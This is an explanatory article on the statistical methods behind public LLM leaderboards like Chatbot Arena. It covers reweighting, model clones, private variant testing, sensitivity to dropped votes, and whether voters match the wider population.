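The usual way to stop sampling rates from affecting the result is to weight each comparison by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability. The fit then maximises

$$\sum_t \frac{1}{\pi(\text{pair}_t)} \log P(\text{winner}_t \text{ beats loser}_t)$$

over all comparisons *t*. A pair that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data gets a weight of $1/\pi$ per comparison, so every pair has the same total influence. In the second row of the table, each B–C or C–A comparison counts ten times as much as an A–B comparison, and the three items tie again.

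Reweighting replaces a compromise that depends on the sampling with a fixed one, in which the strengths are those that fit best when all pairs have equal weight, but it doesn't make the model correct. Equal weight is a convention, and people could reasonably prefer another. On Arena, for example, it gives the contest between the top two models no more weight than a contest between two obsolete ones. The best-fitting strengths also depend on which items are included. Removing C from the cycle turns A's tie with B into a 70-point lead, although nobody's preferences have changed. Arena reduces such jumps by continuing to count votes against retired models.

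Reweighting increases variance. In the second row, it raises the standard error of the difference between A and B from 11 points to 18. The standard error would have been 14 if the same 1,200 comparisons had been spread evenly across the pairs. If there were only 10 B–C comparisons, each would get 100 times the weight of an A–B comparison, and the standard error would rise to 38 points, even with 1,000 direct comparisons of A and B. Analysts can cap the largest weights, but rare pairs then count for less than the target requires, so the result again depends partly on how often each pair was sampled.

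PP-Rank, a method from Sargent and colleagues, aims to reduce the variance by having a language-model judge predict the outcome for every pair on a large set of prompts that no human has rated. It uses the human votes, weighted by $1/\pi$, to correct the judge's errors. The large weights multiply only small errors when the judge is good, and the method learns to give its predictions no weight when it is poor. In simulations that replaced costly comparisons with cheaper ones, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

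### What Arena reweights

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Arena, already weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was shown, explicitly to target a uniform distribution over pairs. The site showed similar models together more often than others. Among the 12 models in the paper's illustration, pairs had between 30 and 3,053 votes, so each vote on the rarest pair would weigh about 100 times as much as one on the most common pair. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* applies the same kind of weights to Arena's data.

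On 23 July 2025, Arena announced an "improved reweighting scheme" that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. The word "improved" suggests that the leaderboard already used some form of weighting. Arena said it made the change because new and retired models had few votes, and warned that it would widen confidence intervals and produce more ties. The code is in the open-source package *Arena-Rank*, which Arena announced under its former name, LMArena. In that announcement, it described the weighting as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly, and said the package powers all of its leaderboards.

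These descriptions don't make clear whether the current weights depend on how often each pair appears, as in the 2024 formula, or on how often each model does. The two methods can give different results. In the second row of the table, A and B each have 1,100 comparisons and C has 200. Dividing each comparison's weight by the product of its two models' totals would still give the A–B pair 1.8 times the influence of each other pair, and A would lead B by about 25 points, whereas weighting by pair would give a tie.

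### When the scores are unbiased

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". This is roughly true if several conditions hold and "unbiased" means centred on the equal-weight compromise. When the model is wrong, that compromise may not match the real win rate of any pair. Chiang and colleagues therefore use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid under misspecification because they estimate the scatter from the data instead of assuming the scatter the model implies. A narrow interval based on these errors shows that Arena has measured the compromise precisely, but it isn't evidence that the model fits.

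The most important condition is that every pair has some minimum chance of meeting, because no weight can restore a pair with no votes. In the last row of the table, B and C never meet, and C comes out 140 points ahead of B, although B would beat C 60% of the time. Weighting changes nothing there, because the two observed pairs already have equal counts. On Arena, retired models can't meet newer ones, and two unreleased models never meet because the policy requires every battle to include a publicly available model. If Bradley-Terry were correct, these gaps would do little harm, since a connected comparison graph would be enough to estimate the ranking.

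Win rates are also hard to estimate for pairs that are very rarely compared. Sargent and colleagues proved that if a pair's sampling probability falls toward zero, the error of any well-behaved estimate of its win rate can't shrink at the usual rate, which is one over the square root of the total number of votes. Using an outside AI judge doesn't remove this limit as long as human preferences are noisy.

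The platform must also choose each pair without knowing how the visitor will vote. Arena can meet this condition because it draws the models first. Keeping the mix of prompts and the voters' tastes stable is harder. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into battles, and it reported that these chats bring longer and harder prompts and more coding. A model retired before then has no such votes, so part of the difference between its score and a newer model's may come from the prompts, and weighting by pair can't separate that part from a real difference between the models.

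Arena also found that the new votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Pair weights don't address either bias, so Arena corrected both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry fit. Pair weights also don't make the voters resemble any wider population, which would require weighting the voters as well.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to large samples. Maximum likelihood still gives an undefeated newcomer infinite strength, whatever the weights.

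### What the fit rewards when people disagree

When every pair has equal weight, a penalised Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their average win rate against all the items. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) credits *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) with first showing this. Under a ridge penalty, an item's actual wins equal its expected wins plus $\lambda s_i$. With equal weights, both terms in that sum are larger for a stronger item, so strengths and average win rates have the same order.

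Ranking by average win rate is essentially the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an item one point for every item ranked below it. It doesn't always favour the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. A Bradley-Terry fit with equal counts ranks items in order of average win rate, so it puts B first, although most people prefer A to both B and C.

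Some people would defend this result, since B is nobody's last choice, but uneven sampling can change it. If A and B are compared with each other more than twice as often as each is compared with C, an unweighted fit puts A first. The same 100 people's preferences could put either answer first, depending on how often the data collectors included C. Each opponent counts in proportion to how often an item was compared with it, so the ranking is a Borda count only if the pairs have equal weight.

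Neither ranking recovers how strongly people prefer one option to another. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with even two kinds of people, no method can reliably recover the population's average preference strengths from pooled comparisons. Suppose half of the raters favour A over B by 10 units and half favour B by 1 unit. A wins about 63% of the time. If the first group favoured A by 100 units instead, A would still win about 63% of the time, but the average preference for A would rise from 4.5 units to 49.5. Collecting more comparisons or weighting them differently can't distinguish the two cases.

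### Near-copies in the data

Weighting every pair equally also lets duplicated items change the result, because each copy adds its own set of pairs. If B′, an exact copy of B, is added to the earlier 60% cycle, A has two opponents that it beats 60% of the time, and C has two that it loses to 60% of the time. Under equal weighting, A moves from a tie to a lead of about 35 points over C, even though C beats A in most of their direct comparisons. The copy helps A because A does well against B, but it does not help B itself, which ends up midway between A and C.

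Responses written by the same language model can be similar enough to act like copies. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an item very similar to an existing one hardly changes the fitted rewards, and they proved that the standard penalised fit lacks this property. Their alternative gives each item *x* a weight $w(x)$, the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other item in the data. The likelihood term for each pair is multiplied by both items' weights:

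$$\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \text{ beats } y)\,\log \sigma(s_x - s_y) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,s_x^2$$

Here *p* is the observed win rate. An item and its near-copy share the same part of the space. In the paper's example, three items on a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third item gives the third and its copy a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the other two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. In the cycle, B and B′ would each get half of B's former weight, which restores the three-way tie.

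The researchers tested this on answers to the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the answers and simulated three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, art ranked highest. The weighted version gave about the same rewards with and without the near-copies.

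This example uses one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers don't claim to know how common such clones are. Their proof assumes many comparisons for every pair, while most training responses appear in only one comparison. It also assumes that each rater likes similar responses about equally. That can fail for factual answers, because the software that measures similarity may score a correct answer and one with a single wrong digit as nearly identical. The method would then give less weight to both, even though a comparison between them is highly informative.

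Arena treats repeated prompts more simply. Since July 2025, it has limited how many votes it keeps on the most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. This prevents a popular test question from dominating the scores, but it doesn't address near-identical models.

### Cloned models and luck

If Bradley-Terry were correct and votes were unlimited, adding a copy of a model would not change any other model's strength. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when votes are limited, a company can benefit from cloning its model because of noise alone. Their proof assumes that Bradley-Terry is correct and that all voters share the same preferences. Each copy gets its own random votes, and the company benefits from whichever copy scores highest. Hays, Li and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect.

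If a company enters two copies of the same model and their errors are independent, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard errors above the model's true score. With 100 votes per copy, the standard error is about 35 points, so the higher score is on average about 20 points too high. With 10,000 votes per copy, it is about 2 points too high. Entering more copies raises the expected best score further. If ten companies have equally good models and enter one copy each, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

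A clone also adds a new competitor for every model, which could hurt the company that submitted it. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small as votes accumulate. With enough models and enough votes per pair, an extra copy helps the company whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of topping a leaderboard the company cares about.

To estimate the gain, they simulated votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Adding a single clone moved some models up seven or more places. Gains were larger in categories such as coding, where pairs of models averaged 30 votes or fewer, and for models whose scores were close to many others. The simulation assumes Bradley-Terry is correct, so it leaves out any further gain or loss from misspecification.

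Reweighting doesn't solve this problem, since all the pairs in the simulation already had equal counts. The researchers propose asking each company to rank its own models before the votes are counted. No model may then score higher than any model its company ranked above it. Suppose a company ranks clone 1 above clone 2. If clone 1 scores 1490 and clone 2 scores 1510, clone 2 drops to 1490, and if the scores are reversed, nothing changes. The company's best score is always the one clone 1 earned, so submitting clone 2 gains it nothing. This method works without the platform knowing which models are clones.

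If companies rank their models correctly, the rule can't increase the largest error on the leaderboard. But a company may have reason to misreport its ranking. It might list a slightly weaker open-weight model first so that an unlucky score elsewhere doesn't hurt that model's chances on a leaderboard for open-weight models. One variant of the rule applies a company's ranking only where the models' confidence intervals overlap, so clear evidence from voters overrides it.

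## Unequal vote counts on public leaderboards

A company's gain from entering several copies of a model depends on how many votes each copy gets before the company picks one. On Arena, the site's rules for testing, sampling and retiring models largely determine that number.

### From anonymous test to retirement

A company can have Arena test a model before releasing it. Under Arena's policy as of October 2026, the site shows the model under an anonymous label until its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the company withdraws it. Arena then shares the results privately with the company and removes the model. Companies may test several variants this way if Arena has capacity, and the public never sees the scores of the variants they drop.

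Once a model is public, the company loses that control. Arena announces the test, won't pause or stop it, and lists the score after at least 1,000 votes. If some of those votes date from anonymous testing, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough people have voted since the release, though the policy doesn't specify how many.

A model's rating is still imprecise after a thousand votes. If its opponents are equally strong and their ratings are already well known, the standard error is about 11 points, so the 95% interval is about 43 points wide. The top two models in November 2026 were 7 points apart. Each model would need about 19,000 votes for a gap that small to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

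How fast a public model collects votes depends on how often Arena shows it. Under Arena's policy, each public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. In April 2026, the policy still listed extra sampling of new and leading models as an example. The October version drops the example but doesn't rule out the practice. Every battle must include a public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so unreleased models can take up to 40% of the places in battles.

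Arena may retire a model when the public can no longer access it, when a newer version exists, or when several companies offer cheaper and strictly better models. It also sometimes discards votes it has already counted. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward.

### Votes from ordinary chats

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its direct (one-model) chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. It began counting these votes on 12 May and announced that it would gradually add those collected since March. The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals of models still in use. Models retired before March get none, so the gap in vote counts between old and new models grows.

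Arena's fit corrects these votes for two advantages, that of the model on the left and that of models from the same organisation as the earlier replies. The second could turn popularity into apparent strength. If people chat mostly with one company's models, that company's models will enter more battles with the advantage. In simplified form, the corrected log-odds that the left model *L* beats the right model *R* are

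$$s_L - s_R + \beta + \gamma\,(o_L - o_R)$$

where *o* is 1 for a model from the same organisation as the earlier replies and 0 otherwise. Suppose the left model wins 54% of battles between equals. Then $\beta$ is 0.16, or 28 points, and the fit gives slightly less credit for a win on the left than for one on the right. A single $\gamma$ removes the average advantage. If voters favour one company's models more strongly than another's, part of the difference will stay in the scores.

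### How often Arena showed each company's models

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited Arena's earlier practice. They combined records of 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 public models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on Arena, and they began the audit after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

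Arena's published data left out battles with unreleased models, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. Their program asked each model who it was, which makes Arena discard the vote. They then worked out each model's share of the day's collected battles and reported the highest share for each provider:

| Provider | Model with the highest share | Battles that day | Share |
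|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "enigma" (unreleased) | 52 of 152 | 34% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| xAI | "anonymous-test" (unreleased) | 22 of 100 | 22% |
| Meta | "gaia" (unreleased) | 27 of 151 | 18% |
| Allen AI | Tülu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | "margherita-plain" (unreleased) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

If 60 models had been equally likely to appear, each would have been in 3.3% of battles. The highest shares are more than ten times that, but they exaggerate the usual differences between companies. They are maximums from small samples, and a company with 25 models in the data has many more chances of a high maximum than a company with one. Most of these shares also belong to models that were new or unreleased at the time. GPT-4.5, for example, reached 34% one day after the date in its name.

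In its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. This partly explains the pattern, since the largest companies often have several leading models. It does less to explain why a new model from Allen AI, a non-profit lab, appeared in only 5 of 151 battles in March 2025, while unreleased models from Google and Meta appeared in several times as many.

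The two sides also gave different figures for the share of Arena's data that goes to open models, largely because they counted different models as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8%, which covers only fully open-source models, and gave its own as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues estimated 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for models with public weights but more restrictive licences. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's number.

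A model that appears ten times as often as another has a standard error about a third as large. The extra votes don't directly favour it if the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold, and reweighting offsets some of the effects of uneven counts if they don't. The main disadvantage for the less-sampled model is a less certain score, and its developer also receives fewer conversations to learn from.

### Retired models

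Singh and colleagues reported that Arena had silently retired 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. They counted a model as retired if it averaged ten battles or fewer in the data for 3 March to 23 April 2025. The 205 seems to include the officially listed models, because they also reported that about 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones were inactive, which adds up to 205. Their separate percentages for silent retirement imply about 170 models, which is still most of the leaderboard.

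The audit used two simulations to show how retiring models could distort a ranking. In the first, four models, A to D, were compared in 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task and then 1,000 mostly on another. D won 27% of its battles on the first task and 63% on the second. The researchers ran the simulation once with D present throughout and once with D retired halfway. Retiring D lowered the ranks of both D and A and raised those of B and C.

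Retiring D changes the simulation's ranking because, on the second task, A beats D 80% of the time and B beats D only 20% of the time. Without those battles, A misses many easy wins and B avoids many losses. If each phase contained only its own task, the ranking would be A, B, D, C with the full data and B, A, C, D with D retired. Giving every pair equal weight doesn't restore the first order, because D's battles on the first task can't replace its missing battles on the second.

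The simulation uses extreme win rates, with D's chance of beating B rising from 10% to 80% between tasks, and it doesn't show how much retirement has changed any real model's score. But Arena's mix of prompts does change, most recently when it began to count direct chats.

The second simulation had seven models with true ratings from 1000 to 1450 and 2,000 battles. The fit recovered the true order when every pair could meet, but it put the four weakest models in the wrong order when the researchers restricted the pairings. If the comparison graph splits into disconnected groups, Ford's condition fails.

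Retirement alone is unlikely to disconnect Arena's comparison graph, because Arena keeps the votes of retired models. With 38 models still active by the audit's count, newcomers could also be compared with many models that had been compared with older ones. The more realistic problem is that the chains of comparisons linking generations are long. Suppose a model from 2024 and one from 2026 are connected only through a chain of three others, with 1,000 votes on each link. The estimated gap between them has a standard error of 22 points, compared with 11 if they had 1,000 direct votes.

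In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count of retired models. It promised to explain its retirement rules more clearly and to mark which models it had retired.

### Choosing the best of many variants

The audit's most serious charge concerned anonymous testing. Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard before Llama 4 launched, along with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They attributed models to companies mainly by asking them "Who are you?", which is imperfect because some of Arena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT. Singh and colleagues found no unreleased models from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew they could test many variants.

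Arena replied that its rules for private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. According to the audit, Cohere had not used private testing before the researchers began their experiments.

The preprint gives conflicting figures for what a company gains from testing many variants. A summary box puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, and the main text at about 50 points for 20. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* as published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, gives no figure. The 100 points may be left over from an earlier plot, because Arena's reply criticised a claim of that size. The smaller figure agrees with a formula in the preprint's appendix, which approximates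 the best variant's expected lead over the average variant as

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\;\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

Here *N* is the number of variants, $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ measures how much their true strengths differ, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard error of each score, about 6.3 points with 3,000 votes.

Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, the audit's formula gives 17.7 points, and an exact calculation gives 14, so the two sides differ little on luck alone. They differ mostly on what to call a gain that comes from real differences between variants. The following table separates the two parts, using exact calculations and 3,000 votes per variant:

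| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain from luck | Variants with a true spread of 20 points: gain in true strength | Same variants: gain from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The appendix counts the whole gain as selection bias and notes that some of it remains however many votes come in. But that part remains because the chosen variant really does win more votes, which supports Arena's argument that any large boost must come from a better model. The audit's complaint about fairness still stands, because a company that enters only one variant can't use Arena's voters to choose among its candidates. The variant that wins the most votes on Arena also may not be the best one for other uses.

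The effect of luck on a score also shrinks as new votes arrive. If the earlier votes still count, a score that is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes will be about 5 points too high after 3,000 more.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. In March 2025, they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena, which gave the lower score as 1054, replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. With intervals of about 20 points either way, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time. The test shows how a company could gain a few places by publishing only the higher score, but it doesn't reveal anything wrong with Arena's scoring.

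Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is harder to explain by luck and probably reflects some real difference, even though Cohere's own tests rated both variants highly.

The audit also used a fine-tuning experiment to argue that conversations from Arena help companies train models to do well there. Arena replied that the experiment measured performance on a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge, not on Arena itself.

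### What Arena has changed

On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced the "preliminary" tag. In its reply to the audit, it had planned to label a model "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The final rule covers every model that Arena first tested anonymously, but it no longer specifies a number of votes. The minimum for listing such models has also fallen, from 2,000 votes to 1,000.

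Arena now discloses that companies may test several variants, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Its criteria for retirement have become less specific. At the time of the audit, a model needed at least 3,000 votes before Arena could retire it in favor of a newer version or a cheaper and better competitor. The current policy has no such threshold and lists reasons for retirement only as examples.

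Arena hasn't adopted the audit's main proposals on private testing, which were to publish every variant's score and cap the number each company could test at once, for example at three. A company can still withdraw an unreleased model and keep its score private. Readers can see from the tag that a score may change, but not how many variants the company tested before choosing the one listed. They would need that number to judge how much luck to expect in the score.

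### Sending votes where they reduce uncertainty

Singh and colleagues also urged Arena to use a sampling rule that Chiang and colleagues had proposed in their 2024 paper on the site. The rule, called active sampling, favours pairs whose win rates would become more certain with one more vote. If pair *a* has $n_a$ votes and each vote has variance $v_a$, the chance of showing the pair next is

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{v_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{v_a}{n_a + 1}}$$

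The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is what it would be after another vote. For a simple win or loss, $v_a$ is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the win rate. With three pairs to choose from, the rule works out as follows:

| Pair | Votes so far | Win rate | Standard error, in percentage points | Gain from one more vote | Chance of being shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
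| A–B | 25 | 50% | 10 | 0.194 | 83% |
| A–C | 100 | 50% | 5 | 0.025 | 11% |
| B–C | 100 | 90% | 3 | 0.015 | 6% |

A–B has a quarter as many votes as A–C and is about eight times as likely to be shown to a visitor. B–C is less likely to be shown than A–C because it is more one-sided, and the results of one-sided contests vary less. As A–B collects votes, the rule sends more visitors to the other pairs.

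This rule suits a leaderboard where every pair's win rate matters equally. But with 427 models, most of the 90,951 pairs involve at least one model that few people still use, and the rule would assign many votes to those pairs unless Arena first restricted the list. To find the best model, a site should collect more votes on close contests near the top. If the goal is to rank new models quickly, it should look at each model's total votes, since a Bradley-Terry fit can combine results against many opponents.

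Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena was using the rule in 2025. Arena's current policy describes near-uniform sampling with adjustments and doesn't mention the rule, so Arena probably isn't using it now either.

### When two votes decide first place

Better sampling can't make a ranking stable when two models are almost equally good. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest sets of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top places. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, removing two (0.003%) changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another, and removing three changed which model came fifth.

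Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method uses an approximation. It gives each vote *n* a weight $w_n$, initially 1, and calculates how the gap $\Delta$ between two models' strengths would respond to a small change in that weight. The gap after removing a set *D* of votes is then approximately

$$\Delta - \sum_{n \in D} \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial w_n}$$

The program starts with the two models closest to the boundary it is testing, such as first and second place. It ranks all votes, including those that involve other models, by their effect on the gap between the two models' scores, and removes the votes that most support the current order. Then it refits the Bradley-Terry model without them. This refit confirms every reversal the program reports, but the program can miss some reversals. It takes less than three minutes on a laptop for a dataset of about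 50,000 votes.

Surprising results affect scores the most. Both removed votes were losses by the second-placed GPT-4 version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. If a model has 5,000 votes, mostly against equally strong models, removing one loss that had a 5% chance of happening raises its score by about 0.13 points. Two votes can therefore swap two models' ranks only when their scores are almost equal.

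Huang and colleagues applied the same test to other leaderboards and to sports results:

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
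| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, was far more stable than the sites where anyone can vote. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because of its expert raters and well-designed questions. The expert raters can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also fairly stable with an AI judge. It also compares only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would make its ranking stable with any raters. Basketball results involve no careless voting, yet 17 games out of 109,892 were enough to change the top team.

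Worst-case removal answers a different question from sampling error. It measures what would happen if someone deleted exactly the votes that matter most, not how much a result would vary with another random group of voters. Three contests between two models show how far apart the answers can be:

| Votes | Wins for the leader | Chance of at least this many wins if the models are equal | Votes to remove to reverse the order |
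|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 5 (50%) |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 2.3% | 201 (2.0%) |
| 1,000,000 | 501,500 | 0.1% | 3,001 (0.3%) |

Reversing the first result takes half of the votes even though it could easily be luck, while removing 0.3% of the votes reverses the last, which is almost certainly a real difference. A small percentage mostly indicates that two models are close, and large datasets can detect small differences reliably, so the 0.003% doesn't mean that Chatbot Arena's rankings in general are noise. For those two GPT-4 versions, an ordinary confidence interval would already have shown that the data were insufficient to rank them.

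Confidence intervals don't fully remove this sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found cases where a model was the sole leader based on bootstrap intervals, but no longer was after they removed a small share of votes. This can happen whenever a lead is barely statistically significant.

The method is more useful for finding votes to inspect than for deciding which ones to delete. An AI judge rated both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes as atypical of what users would prefer. But even excellent models sometimes lose to weak ones, so a site that deleted every such upset would overrate its strongest models.

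Leaderboards do remove votes, but they don't select the votes whose removal would change the rankings most. Arena has filtered out people with statistically unusual voting patterns since September 2025. When it began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings changed only slightly, but Arena warned that scores based on fewer votes could move more. Deliberate manipulation is closer to the worst case, because someone trying to change a ranking can focus on a close contest.

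## Leaderboards whose voters do not match the population

A ranking can mislead even when nobody manipulates it, because the people who vote may want different things from the people who use the models. Suppose 70% of developers prefer model X to model Y, but only 40% of other people do. If developers cast 80% of the votes, X wins 64% of them (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%). But if developers are only 10% of the population, 43% of the population prefers X. X would rate about 100 Elo points above Y based on the votes, but about 49 points below Y based on the whole population's preferences.

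Increasing the number of votes from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error of the 64% from 1.5 percentage points to 0.15, but the result stays 21 points away from what the population prefers. Six people drawn at random from the population would give a typical error of 20 points, so they would be about as accurate as any number of votes from this pool.

### Who votes on Arena

In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, but its public datasets contain little information about its users. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) could group voters only by the language of their prompts.

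Singh and colleagues write that Arena's users lean toward developers, and *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) describes them as researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters. The prompts fit that description. Maths and coding made up 17% of English-language battles from April to July 2025, by Caoui's classification, compared with 5.1% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. However, the 80% in the example is invented, and nobody can calculate the real share of developers from Arena's public data.

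Prompt languages are better documented, though the figures don't fully agree:

| Period | English share of Arena prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | over 80% (chart) or 76% (text) | Singh and colleagues |
| June to August 2024 | 54% | Caoui |
| January 2025 | nearly 50% (chart) or 57% (text) | Singh and colleagues |
| April to July 2025 | 52% | Caoui |

LMArena (2025) also put the English share at slightly more than half in mid-2025, with prompts in over 100 languages. Most of the fall in the English share therefore seems to have happened by the summer of 2024. The shares of other languages rose and fell quickly. Russian went from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and was back to 6.2% by January 2025.

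Shifts in the mix of prompts can change a model's score even when voters' preferences stay the same. If a model wins 45% of English battles and 55% of the rest, its overall win rate is 47% when English makes up 80% of prompts and 50% when it makes up half. That is a gain of 21 Elo points, three times the gap between the top two models in November 2026.

Some models appeal more to certain language groups than to others. Khalaf and colleagues calculated how often two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would disagree about which of two models is better. The rate was 42% to 47% for the five pairs of models with the most disagreement. For example, non-English groups strongly preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, although the Claude model was stronger overall. Because these pairs are the most extreme, the rates overstate how much language groups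 usually disagree.

### Weighting groups by their share of the population

Post-stratification is the standard correction. An analyst estimates the result within each group, then averages the groups by their population shares $W_g$:

$$\hat p = \sum_g W_g\, \hat p_g$$

This gives 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40%, or 43%. Because the sample has 800 developers and 200 others, each non-developer's vote now counts 36 times as much as a developer's. That raises the standard error from 1.5 points to 3.1, about what a random sample of 250 people would give. If only 10 of the 1,000 voters were non-developers, the standard error would be 14 points.

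Dividing a population by several traits at once produces many small groups. Six age brackets, two sexes, five levels of education and 50 states make 3,000 cells, most of which would have few or no respondents in a survey of 1,000 people. Multilevel post-stratification handles these sparse cells by shrinkage. It fits one model to everyone, with an effect for each age bracket, each level of education and so on, and pulls effects estimated from few people toward the average.

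Suppose true support for X varies between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points around a mean of 50%. If 2 of 10 people in a group prefer X, the estimate for that group moves from 20% to 41%. If 200 of 1,000 do, it moves only to 21%. The small group's estimate comes mostly from the rest of the sample, which makes it steadier but less specific to that group. This is a problem if the group with few raters makes up most of the population. Pulling the estimate for non-developers toward a mean dominated by developers brings back part of the error that the weights were meant to remove.

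### HUMAINE: a leaderboard with recruited voters

Prolific's *HUMAINE* applies this approach to chatbots. Prolific recruited the voters through its own service, which sells researchers access to paid study participants. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that self-selected voters are a problem, although it has published the data for others to check.

The first release ranked 27 models using 21,352 judgments. Prolific aimed for about 1,000 participants in each of 22 groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation in the US and the UK. It over-sampled small groups so that each would have enough data, then used census weights to restore their real proportions. Participants chose their own topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities,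 such as communication style.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, all of Prolific, describe the analysis and extend it to 28 models and 23,404 participants. They use a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which adds ties and group effects to the usual formula. The advantage of model *i* over model *j* for a given rater is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 3}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)$$

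where *θ* is a model's baseline strength and Δ*u* is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of each outcome are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \quad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

A larger *ν* means more ties. Two equal models tie 10% of the time if *ν* is 0.22 and 65% of the time if it is 3.7.

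The adjustments on each axis average zero, and the model estimates their typical size, *τ*, from the data. The prior for *τ* has a mean of 1/12. A group effect of that size turns an even contest into about 52 to 48, and the model estimates larger effects only when the votes support them.

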